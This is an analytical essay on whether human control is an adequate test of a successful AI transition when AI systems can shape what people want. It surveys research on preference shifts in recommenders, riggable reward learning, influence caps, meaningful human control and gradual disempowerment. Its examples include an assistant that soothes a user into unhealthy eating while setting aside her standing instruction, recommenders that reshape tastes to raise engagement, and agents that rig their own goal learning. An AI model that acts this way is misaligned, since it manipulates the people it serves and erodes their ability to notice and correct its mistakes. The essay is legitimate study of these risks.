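# Legitimacy, endorsement, welfare and non-domination as alternatives to human control in judging the AI transition

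## Human control as a test of success, and why shaped preferences put it in doubt

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed people at most intellectual work, and in which societies decide how much to leave to them. A success standard is a condition for judging whether the transition went well. Some standards describe a final outcome, such as a society in which everyone flourishes. Others describe an intermediate stage. For example, *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, describes a society able to steer itself towards a near-best future. A third kind of standard sets only minimum conditions and leaves open what happens beyond them.

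A popular minimum standard for a successful AI transition is that humanity survives and stays in control. Human control here means that outcomes depend on what people want and that people can change course. For example, if a town's residents want its AI-run buses to stop at the hospital, the buses stop there, and if the residents change their minds next year, the route changes.

AI systems can change what people want, which casts doubt on human control as a test of success. If a system shifts a population's wishes and then satisfies them, people get what they want, but it is not obvious that they are in control in any sense worth having. Other possible tests are whether power over people is legitimate, whether people endorse the result, whether their lives go well, and whether anyone lives at another's mercy. Whether any of these is a better test depends on what exactly is wrong with using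 control.

### Why control makes an attractive minimum

People who agree about little else can agree on human control as a test of success. A monk and a property developer may disagree about what a good society is, but both want humanity to survive and want to keep the chance of persuading others later.

Control also lets people correct their mistakes. Anthropic, an AI company, makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct it intends for its Claude models. The company holds that humanity need not get everything about the transition right, but must avoid mistakes it cannot recover from. Training is imperfect, so a model may turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people have to be able to find and correct these before they spread. This narrow form of oversight requires only that the model not undermine the appropriately authorised people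 who act as a check on it, not that it obey every user. Anthropic prioritises this oversight specifically for the current period of development.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a further reason in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where he defines the problem, roughly, as getting the benefits of very capable AI without losing control of it. He sets aside what he calls "more exacting standards" because anyone who met the narrower goal would have safe, superintelligent help with the harder ones. He grants that the narrower goal is not "enough on its own", especially where competitive pressure continues.

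These last two arguments treat human control as a means for people to notice and correct mistakes, with AI help if needed. This works only if people still see a mistake as a mistake when it happens.

Official definitions of losing control leave out where people's wishes come from. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes for comparison the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Both definitions concern only what people can do to the AI.

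The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control and effects on people's preferences as separate topics, largely by choice. It lists persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but defines it as the ability to convince others to act or to believe something, with no mention of wanting. Effects on how people form preferences appear in a separate section on autonomy, under "authenticity", which means having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. A footnote partly connects the two topics by distinguishing "active" loss of control, which the loss-of-control section covers, from a "passive" kind in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that their control wears away. A transition could therefore pass the report's test for control and still do badly on authenticity.

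### What preference shaping is, and what it is not

Preference shaping occurs when an AI system changes what people want, whether or not anyone intended it. "Want" has a broad sense here. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) count as a preference any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. They class preferences as conative states, which concern how the world ought to be, rather than cognitive states, which concern how it is.

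That distinction separates shaping from a mere change of belief. Suppose an assistant tells a man that his usual café has closed, and he stops walking there but wants the coffee as much as ever. If the café is open, he can complain that the assistant misinformed him, and he will go back once he learns the truth. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, agree that a shift due only to new beliefs, or to a full stomach, should generally not count as a change in a person's preferences. They add that the line is hard to find in practice, because the methods developers use to infer preferences from behaviour also pick up beliefs, moods and biases.

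Coercion also differs from shaping preferences because it changes what people do without changing what they want. The victim of a mugging hands over his wallet but still wants to keep it, so he has a motive to resist and a reason to call the police afterwards. If his wishes had changed so that he wanted to give the wallet away, he would have no motive to resist and no reason to report it.

Ordinary persuasion is harder to separate from preference shaping, because the two overlap. Persuasion is an open attempt to influence someone by giving reasons the person can weigh. An AI system that argues a user into caring about the treatment of hens has persuaded her, and if she now wants something she did not want before, it has also shaped her preferences. But a system can shape people's preferences without giving any argument, and without anyone trying to change them. Franklin and colleagues point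 out that behaviour produces preferences as well as resulting from them. For example, a recommender system shows people certain videos, they acquire a taste for what they watch, and the system then adjusts to the new taste, though its operator may have wanted only clicks.

The term "preference shaping" is neutral. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues note that influencing the user may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. Change in itself is not objectionable either, since people's preferences change anyway. Showing that an AI system *caused* a change requires a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. If someone would have tired of kale by March anyway, the AI system she talked to in February did not cause that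 change.

### Alice and her diet assistant

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example of the difficulty at the scale of one person. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

So far the assistant has not influenced anyone. The only question is whether it should obey the wishes Alice expressed when she foresaw her weakness or the ones she has now that she is hungry. Friends and spouses face the same question all the time.

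The assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. The trained assistant therefore soothes her, sets aside her original wishes and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied and approves of the influence that brought her there, but initial Alice would have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative.

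Alice's kitchen does rather well when judged by human control. What she eats depends on what she asks for. She can change the order, change the assistant's instructions or switch it off, and it resists none of this. She doesn't want salad tonight, but she would have it if she did.

A defender of control can say that control failed in this case because the assistant did not carry out Alice's original instruction. But the result would be no less troubling if she had only hoped to eat better and had never mentioned it. It also matters how the assistant soothes her. If it tells her that fried food is harmless, it changes her beliefs, and accurate information would undo the damage. A purer case of shaped preferences is one in which Alice knows the risks as well as she ever did but has stopped minding them.

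Alice's case also applies to groups. Carroll and colleagues remark that their model seems easy to adapt to the combined preferences of a group. An electorate, for example, could stop minding how much of its government AI systems run. Every vote would still count, but nobody would vote to take back any of that control.

### The argument against control

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People have control when outcomes depend on what they want and they can change course.
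2. AI systems can change what people want.
3. So outcomes can depend on what people want, and people can be able to change course, after an AI system has settled what they want.
4. Some transitions that fit this description have not gone well.
5. So human control can hold in a transition that has not gone well.

Step 1 is a definition, and a defender of control may want a richer one that includes conditions on how people came by their wishes. Step 2 is a modest claim. Franklin and colleagues go further and call any attempt to build AI that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. Step 3 is a stronger claim than step 2, because settling what people want is more than changing it a bit. A system that leaves a city slightly fonder of cycling, for example, has not decided anything for the city. The argument requires only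 that the stronger effect be possible, but how much anyone should worry depends on how strong real effects are.

The argument's moral claim is step 4, which the example of Alice is meant to support. Someone might reject that support by holding that getting what you want is all that makes an outcome good, however you came to want it, and that final Alice is therefore doing fine. Steps 1 to 3 give a person who believes this no reason to object to control as a test of success. I suspect most people would not accept this view if Alice were their own daughter.

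Human control can coexist with failure when people's preferences have been shaped, as was already true of an electorate raised on propaganda. The argument would prove too much if it implied that shaped preferences cancel control, because then no society would ever have had any. Parents and churches shape preferences, and Carroll and colleagues mention advertising, political campaigns, therapy, schooling and government "nudge units", the teams that design choices to steer behaviour. AI may shape preferences to a greater degree, because a system could adjust to each person's responses over years, for a large share of the population at once.

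### Insufficient, ill-defined or wrong

It is easy to conclude more from this argument than it supports. At least three related conclusions are possible. The first is that control is insufficient, so a transition could have it and still not count as a success. The second is that control is ill-defined, because once AI changes people's wishes there is no fact about whether outcomes follow them. The third, and most ambitious, is that control is the wrong standard and another should replace it.

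Steps 1 to 5 show only that human control is not sufficient for success. It could still be necessary, just as a car needs working brakes even though they don't guarantee a good destination.

Showing that human control is not enough for success matters, even though Carlsmith concedes something close to it. Those who defend a minimal standard can make that concession because they expect people in control to fix the rest later. Preference shaping threatens that expectation. Final Alice has all the power she needs to correct the mistake, but she will never use it because she no longer thinks there is one.

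The argument does not by itself show that control is ill-defined. Suppose Alice wakes up one Monday wanting salad again, and the assistant brings it, but then spends two weeks soothing her until she is back on burgers. What she ate that Monday depended on what she wanted, while what she ate over the month depended mostly on the assistant. Both statements are definite once the period is fixed. There may, however, be no answer to *which* Alice's wishes ought to count over the whole month. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find fault with all of them. Some would encourage undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best thing for the system to do is nothing. They suspect that no definitive account of the best conduct exists when preferences change. That would make control ill-defined only if control means control by the *right* wishes,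 and an engineer can check whether Alice can switch the assistant off without assuming this.

To show that control is the wrong standard, one would also have to name another condition that captures what people valued in control, show that it avoids the same trouble, and show that people would not lose their means of correcting mistakes if control were dropped as a test. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the work involved. The literature is small, and three of the paper's four authors also worked on one or other of the two papers above. The paper argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, which should conform instead to norms suited to their social role, such as the norms for a good assistant. Part of its case is that preferences change. It also argues that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values,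 that some values may have no common measure, and that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable. These arguments concern what an AI system should aim at, not whether a transition went well.

They propose replacing preferences with norms that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. But agreement is also an attitude, so an AI system that can change what Alice wants for dinner can perhaps change what she would agree to.

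### Could an AI meet the standard by changing people?

That suggests we should ask whether an AI system could meet each alternative standard by changing people instead of treating them better. Any standard that could be met this way has the same problem as human control.

One way to test a standard is to compare two versions of the transition that differ only in how the system influences people's attitudes. Alice gets the same burgers and has the same arteries in both, but in the second she has stopped minding. If the verdict is better for the second version, changing people's attitudes is enough to improve it. But changing someone's attitudes can itself be a way of treating them better. A good music teacher leaves her pupils loving something they used to find dull, and it is no mistake for a standard to count this in her favor. An improved verdict is therefore a reason for suspicion, and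 someone still has to judge whether the change in attitudes was good.

Standards can fail this test in three ways. This division is the report's own and does not come from the works above, though Alice's case illustrates it.

A standard may use shaped attitudes as *evidence*. Suppose success means that people are healthy, and a ministry measures health by asking them how they feel. Final Alice feels splendid, so the ministry records a success. It is wrong, because her health doesn't depend on what she reports. The AI has corrupted the measurement without changing her health, so a blood test would correct the error.

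Under other standards, success *consists in* people's attitudes. If a transition succeeds when people approve of it at the end, final Alice's approval makes it a success, and a blood test can't help because there is no further fact for it to reveal. Carroll and colleagues say that judging an AI system's conduct by the person's final preferences gives the system "carte blanche" for influence, since the evaluations of the person's earlier selves don't count at all. The only remedy is to change the standard, for instance by restricting whose attitudes count or how they may have formed. Human control, as defined above, has this weakness because what people want is part of its definition.

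Finally, people who have themselves been shaped may *choose and apply* the standard. Even if the standard is health, measured soundly and without regard to anyone's feelings, somebody still has to decide that health is what matters, what counts as healthy, and whether to act when the figures are poor. If the members of the health ministry spent ten years with assistants like Alice's, they might come to think that a sensible definition of health leaves more room for burgers, or that health targets are joyless. The outcome would still be bad by the old standard, but nobody would be using that standard any more. The norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to agree on are vulnerable in the same way, both when stakeholders agree on them and whenever anyone has to interpret them.

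No standard is wholly safe from this last failure, because people have to apply every standard. That makes it a poor reason for preferring one alternative to another, unless they differ in how much they leave to later judgment. A condition that is written down early and can be checked with instruments leaves people whose preferences have been shaped less to reinterpret than one that requires a new judgment every year, but it also leaves them less room to correct the condition if it was wrong from the start.

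## Keeping control as the test, with conditions on how preferences form

A defender of human control can accept that control is not sufficient for success and still keep it as the test, because people normally deal with an insufficient condition by adding further conditions. A landlord who discovers that tenants with steady incomes sometimes wreck the flat keeps asking about income and starts asking for references too.

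Another reason to repair control as the test, rather than replace it, is that control lets a country correct its mistakes. Suppose a country adopts welfare as its test instead and gives AI systems irrevocable power to raise it. If the officials who defined welfare forgot about friendship, the country is stuck with their definition. A country that keeps control can make the same mistake and correct it ten years later. It can also correct a mistake about legitimacy or endorsement, so losing control is worse than misjudging any one of the other standards.

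That argument assumes that people will still recognise the mistake, but they may not if AI systems have shaped their preferences. A repaired standard therefore adds a third condition. Outcomes must depend on what people want, people must be able to change course, and AI systems must not have determined what people want. It is hard to say what the third condition requires. Four proposals offer an answer, though most concern single systems, such as a news feed or a weapon, rather than a whole society.

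### Scoring a system by the preferences people would have had without it

Developers of recommender systems increasingly train them to maximise engagement over the long run. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that this rewards a system for making its users easier to please by shifting their tastes towards those that bring more clicks. The usual engagement score does not measure the change, so a system that completely replaced a user's tastes would still score well as long as she kept clicking.

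Their remedy has five steps:

1. Collect records of what a platform showed its users and what they chose, and train a model on them that predicts how preferences develop.
2. Before deploying a new recommender, use the model to simulate how it would change those users.
3. Simulate the same users under a baseline. One candidate is their initial preferences, held fixed. Another is "natural preference shifts", which means the preferences they would develop if the recommender picked items at random.
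4. Compare how much users value the items they choose with how much they would have valued the same items under the baseline.
5. Train the recommender on a score that adds both baseline valuations to ordinary engagement.

In the model, an item *x* and a person's preferences *u* are both lists of numbers, and the product *x·u* is the value of the item to that person. The distance between the actual course of her preferences and the baseline course is

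D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(baseline) ],

where the sum runs over time and E is the average over chance. If Alice now rates a burger at 9 and would have rated it at 3 without her assistant, that dinner adds 6 to D.

Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, and scored three recommenders in three ways:

| Preferences used for scoring | Long-run training | Short-sighted training | Long-run training with baseline scores added |
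|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had produced and lowest when judged by users' initial preferences. Adding the baseline scores reversed this pattern but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company might disagree.

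These users were simulated, and the experiment's design rewarded manipulation. A real platform also cannot observe preferences directly, so it would have to rely on the predictive model. That model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one. Judged by the random baseline, it valued that recommender's items at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. An error like this matters little when choosing the better of two recommenders. But a success standard needs a pass mark, and if that mark were zero, the estimate would have let a manipulative system pass.

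The added scores outweigh the incentive to influence users but do not remove it, because current engagement still makes up a third of the total. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove it altogether. They call a part of the world a "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, and their main example is a user's preferences. Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which some paths from the system's action to its reward run through the user's preferences. The developers then compute the reward as if those preferences had developed under some default action, so the system gains no reward by changing them.

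In a toy example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Under the new objective, the robot's score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. A recommender built this way would respond to a user's new taste but would gain nothing by creating one.

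Removing a system's incentive to change preferences does not prevent it from changing them, though. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore gives safety only where the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically amid many influences, but they also describe a case in which these beliefs would not be stable because the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises her. Proving that a state is stable remains an open problem, although a single counterexample can show that it is not.

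This repair does well at preventing an AI from meeting the standard by changing people, because a system trained this way cannot raise its score by doing so. But the added clause requires that AI systems have not settled what people want, and they can settle it as firmly by accident as on purpose. If Alice stops caring about her health because of an accident in the training data, she is no better placed to notice the mistake than if the system had intended the change.

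### Choosing a baseline

Initial preferences are easy to understand and record, but they leave no room for growth and can also preserve damage already done. In the later paper that introduced Alice, Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him if the system's developers record them before he has seen any conspiracy theories, but if they record them after he has become a believer, the best policy by that score is to show him conspiracy theories for ever. A therapy chatbot has the same defect if it learns its patient's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy thinking.

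Random recommendations at least let preferences change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues offer them as a stand-in for the better case of a user who could take in all the available content and freely choose how her tastes develop. But a stream of random videos isn't anyone's natural environment. The videos also exist because earlier recommenders rewarded people for making them, so even a random selection is influenced by older technology.

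This objection applies to any baseline. Suppose a woman has used a video app for fifteen years before she gets her first AI assistant. The app has helped to form her tastes. If the baseline starts on the day she gets the assistant, it counts those tastes as her own. If it starts before the app, someone has to estimate who she would have been without it, and earlier influences such as television raise the same problem.

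The defender's best reply is that a baseline only needs to be independent of the system under test, not free of every other influence. In a drug trial, the patients who get the placebo have often smoked and eaten badly for decades, and the comparison still shows what the drug does. Likewise, a baseline can show what an AI system did to a person whom other things had already shaped. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also treat a large departure from the baseline only as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm, and they use two baselines so that they don't have to rely on either one alone.

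I think this reply succeeds in defending the measurement, but is less successful in defending the preferences that the measurement protects. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper that treats preference change as something to govern, Kanwal and Tran (2026) concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing course already contains harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. A system that leaves a man to drink himself to death would pass the test, because it has not influenced him.

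In a society with many AI systems, one system's influence is harder to isolate than a drug's effect in a trial. Suppose Alice's assistant and her supermarket's app would each have been enough to make her stop caring about her health. Removing either one would change nothing, so a test that removes one at a time would find that neither influenced her. Comparing her with an Alice who uses no AI systems doesn't exclude all AI influence, because her friends and the people who write her newspaper use them too. By the time a generation has grown up with AI tutors, there may be no usable evidence about what its members would have wanted without AI, and perhaps no definite answer either. The baseline works best for one product over a few months, but a test for the transition has to cover everybody over decades.

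### Capping the influence

A cap allows some influence and limits its size. In Kanwal and Tran's scheme it is one of five constraints on an AI system, alongside others such as not worsening people's factual errors. They write θₜ for a person's preferences at time *t*, π for the system's policy and π₀ for the baseline policy. The influence at time *t* is the distance *d* between the preferences one would expect under each:

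Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] ).

A policy is admissible only if it satisfies two limits, a cumulative budget *B* and a per-step maximum δ:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 records how much Alice minds about eating badly. Let the budget be 3 and the per-step maximum 1. Without the assistant her concern would have slipped a little anyway, and with it her concern slips faster:

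| Week | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The assistant exceeds the per-step limit in week 3 and the cumulative budget in week 4. Her own slide from 8.0 to 7.2 does not count against the assistant.

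Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step maximum to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole gap at a given moment, not its growth since the previous one. An assistant that opens a gap of 0.9 in the first week and then holds it there never breaks the per-step limit, though its influence was more sudden than anything in the table. An easy correction would be to apply the limit to the change in the gap from one week to the next. The same assistant's running total reaches 3.6 in week 4, which breaks the budget even though Alice has moved no further since the first week. Any lasting change, however small, will use up a fixed budget if the period is long enough.

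Averaging can hide influence too. Suppose a system pushes half its users to the left and half to the right by the same amount. If the formula is applied to the whole population, the measured influence is zero because the expected preference doesn't change. Comparing the full distribution of preferences would reveal the split.

A more basic objection is that a cap treats teaching and manipulation alike. A tutor who teaches a boy to love mathematics may move his preferences by 4 points, while a system that flatters him into buying trainers may move them by half a point, so the cap forbids the tutoring but permits the flattery. A lower cap would rule out more teaching and still allow a small push on every voter in a close election.

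Kanwal and Tran respond by varying the baseline by context. In education, the comparison could be with a human tutor, so that an AI tutor is penalized only for influence beyond what a good teacher would have had. This seems sensible, but the moral judgment now lies in the choice of baseline. Someone has to decide that the boy is receiving education and that a human tutor is the right comparison. An advertiser would like its system compared with a human salesman. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a model that includes preference change cannot determine what counts as alignment unless someone also decides which changes are improvements.

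A better reply from defenders is that a cap can be useful without distinguishing good influence from bad. Towns set speed limits even though they slow ambulances as well as getaway cars. A cap gives Alice time to review the assistant before her preferences change much. If they can shift only slightly in a month, she still has most of her original concerns at the end of it and can still recognize a mistake. This protects the assumption that the case for control depends on.

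How long the protection lasts depends on when the budget renews. If each year's baseline starts from Alice's preferences at the beginning of that year, the system can shift them by the permitted amount every year, and after twenty years they could be far from what they would have been without it. If the baseline stays fixed at the first year, the limit applies to the total shift, but someone has to know how she would have developed over twenty years without the system.

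### Learning that an AI system cannot steer

Some AI systems learn their goals while already acting on them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when such a system can push its own learning towards goals that are easier to achieve. Their running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Banking, the easier career, is worth 10 points to a child who has learned to want it, while medicine is worth 1 point to a child who has learned to want that.

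They define two properties. Write *h* for the full history of what the agent does and observes, π for its policy, and ξ for its initial beliefs about which world it is in. Let *e(h)* be the average of the goals it might learn from that history, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is **unriggable** if, from any point onwards,

Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

has the same value for every policy π. In words, nothing the agent does changes what it can expect to learn.

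A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on facts about the world and the agent merely finds those facts out. Formally, there has to be a rule η that assigns probabilities to goals *R* given the world μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The history affects the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, and it affects the learned goal in no other way.

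If the child knows her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she picks her career by picking whom to ask. She would ask her mother even at a penalty of 1 point, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1, although the penalty leaves her worse off whichever career is right. If she knows her parents agree but doesn't know which career they will name, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

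In a case between these, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Her chance of hearing "banker" is one half whomever she asks, so she cannot rig the process. Yet when her parents disagree, the career she learns still depends on whom she asked. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this matters. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and before the toss the agent can swap its goal so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The chance that it ends up with the goal "White wins" is one half either way, so the process counts as unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to swap because losing on purpose is easy.

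They also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them and took the money. This earned −0.1 points under the correct goal but 4.9 under the agent's own scoring, which still gave the banker's goal half the weight because the agent had not asked. For Alice, the equivalent would be an assistant that never brings up her health because it can predict the answer.

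The remedy is again a counterfactual. Suppose people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it, but if the envelope will be filled in an hour's time, the agent can write the goal itself. If told to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched it on, the agent gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues observe that this is a special case of their method, so it has the same problem of choosing a baseline.

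An AI system with an uninfluenceable goal cannot meet that goal by changing people. But Armstrong and colleagues say near the end of their paper that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and human control requires that people can change course. A system that lets people revise its goals has something to gain by influencing the revisions, while one that ignores their revisions removes much of the control that the uninfluenceable goal was meant to save. Spizzirri (2026) raises a related objection in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that any written account of human values becomes dangerous once it stops updating, because the AI systems that follow it change the world it was written for.

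A defender can answer that an uninfluenceable goal can still change. The system could aim at what people would have wanted this year without it, including every change of mind they would have had, and keep learning about that over time. But the people in that counterfactual have never lived with the system. If its buses turn out to strand night-shift nurses, only the real residents know this. The method therefore filters out corrections that only experience with the system can prompt, which are often the ones that matter most.

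Another answer is to have the system learn its goal in a way it cannot influence, and to give people a separate power to stop the system or replace the goal. This seems the more promising answer, but the original worry still applies to the power to stop the system, since people whose preferences have been shaped may not use it. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise exists that is "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify.

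### Human reasons and responsible people

A different repair comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control", so that people and not computers would decide about lethal force and answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, noted that nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and built one from philosophical work on free will. It has two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation. "Tracing" requires that one can always follow an outcome back to at least one human "along the chain of design and operation", and that this person has a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

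*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains tracking in terms of whether a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, whereas traditional engineering looks at the causal link between operator and machine. Tracking therefore doesn't require anyone to be operating the controls. For example, a driverless bus that waits when it detects an old man hurrying to the stop tracks a reason that any decent driver would have acted on, though nobody told it to wait.

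This helps with Alice because reasons can outlast wants. The health of her arteries is a reason to eat less fried food whether or not she cares about it. An assistant that tracked this reason would not have accepted soothing her as a solution. Tracing also helps because it leads to people the assistant has not been soothing, the developers who chose her future satisfaction as the target.

Whether an AI could still meet the standard by changing people depends on what counts as a reason. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, notes that applying the tracking condition requires deciding whose reasons and which reasons count, and so which norms and values the system should follow. If they are the reasons that the controllers currently recognise, a system could change what they recognise and go on tracking it perfectly.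 Changing people's views wouldn't help the system if Alice's health counts as a reason whatever anyone thinks of it, but the standard then contains a judgment about what is good for Alice. A defender can accept this and say that control was always supposed to serve people's real reasons. But control is then no longer neutral between the monk and the property developer, and that neutrality was much of its appeal.

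The tracing condition has a practical weakness, because a person can occupy the right place in the chain and still contribute very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that involving a human does not guarantee that the human is effective, especially when a system works too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often lack the full picture and tend to accept what an automated system proposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's demand for moral understanding is meant to exclude a supervisor who merely signs off on decisions, but it does so only while somebody can still tell whether the supervisor understands the decisions or approves them out of habit.

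### A power that nobody uses

All four repairs leave people with the power to reverse course, and all depend on somebody using it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives and incremental progress in AI could erode humanity's influence over the systems that run society, without a takeover, a hostile system or a single breakthrough. They argue that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

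The town with the AI-run buses shows how formal authority could survive such a process. In the first year, the council overrules the system every month. By the fifth year, the last employee who could plan a route by hand has retired. By the tenth, residents have chosen homes and jobs to suit the timetable, and the council approves it each spring in four minutes. The council can still order a new route, because no bylaw has changed.

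The council's power may go unused for either of two reasons. The first is that the council wants a different timetable but has nobody able to draw one up. In that case people cannot change course, and control has failed by its original definition. A defender of the control test can say so without adding a condition, provided the test looks at what people can do in practice instead of what the law permits. The second is that, after ten years with the system, the council is like Alice, able to change course but with no wish to. Only a condition on how preferences form can identify this as a failure.

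Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The hypothesis also doesn't supply an alternative to control. Kulveit and colleagues hope for societal systems that remain "meaningfully guided by human values and preferences", but a system that had shaped those preferences could appear to meet this standard.

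Defenders of control can say that an unused power is still worth having, as a fire extinguisher is. A council that keeps its authority over the buses preserves it for later members who may see things differently, and for the minority who dislike the timetable now. We would also expect the council to leave that authority unused if the service were good.

Real satisfaction with the service and preferences the service has shaped look the same from outside, so a defender of the control test should want a way to tell them apart. The town could keep a few people trained to plan routes, and run the buses on the timetable they produce for one month a year. It could also ask newcomers, who have not spent ten years with the system, to review the service before the council votes. These exercises would show whether the town's power over the system still works and provide new evidence for a baseline.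 But they would cost money and cause late buses every year, and residents who see nothing wrong with the current timetable would vote on whether to continue them.

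## Procedural legitimacy

A change or a power is procedurally legitimate if it is acceptable because of how it came about and how it operates, whatever its results. As a success standard, this would mean that the transition went well if AI systems changed people's wants only in acceptable ways and gained power over people only by acceptable routes. For example, if the town's residents vote to keep their bus system as it is, the weight of that vote depends on how they came to want the system. The vote would be weak support if the system had quietly steered them for ten years, and much better support if they had spent those years trying other timetables and arguing about them.

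Alice's case shows the appeal of this standard. Final Alice will tell an inspector that everything is fine, but if the inspector looks into how she got there, he will find that the developers rewarded the assistant for her satisfaction and that it set her original instruction aside. Her contentment does not change those facts. The standard can also distinguish a mathematics tutor from a flattering shoe salesman, which a cap on influence could not do. It does not depend on whether mathematics is better than trainers, so the monk and the property developer could both accept it.

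We should judge the process that changed someone's wants separately from the power that used it. A legitimate power could use a bad process, for example if a lawfully elected government put a mood-altering drug in the water supply. A dictator's radio station could broadcast a string quartet that a listener comes to love by listening carefully, and nothing would be wrong with how she came to love it.

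### Three ways to come to love jazz

In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change, and that some changes are legitimate and others are not. She illustrates the difference with three people who end up loving jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend took him to. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs, to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts recommending many videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

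All three acquire the same taste, so the taste cannot explain why Elsa's case is worse. Ammann looks at two features of the process: how far the person determined it herself, and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's case has both features. He began with what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a reason based on a value that a person so far only partly grasps, and he could have stopped going to concerts in any week. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meeting, but after that the cult exploited her psychology and weakened her ability to leave.

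Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not know the value of jazz at the start, and the company designed the platform's algorithm more to serve its commercial interests than to broaden users' tastes. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop. Ammann leaves the case undecided. This matters for judging AI systems because much preference shaping probably resembles Finley's case more than Daniel's or Elsa's.

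Ammann presents her criteria as an incomplete starting point. She plans to test them on parenting and education, where they are bound to work poorly, since small children determine very little of their own upbringing.

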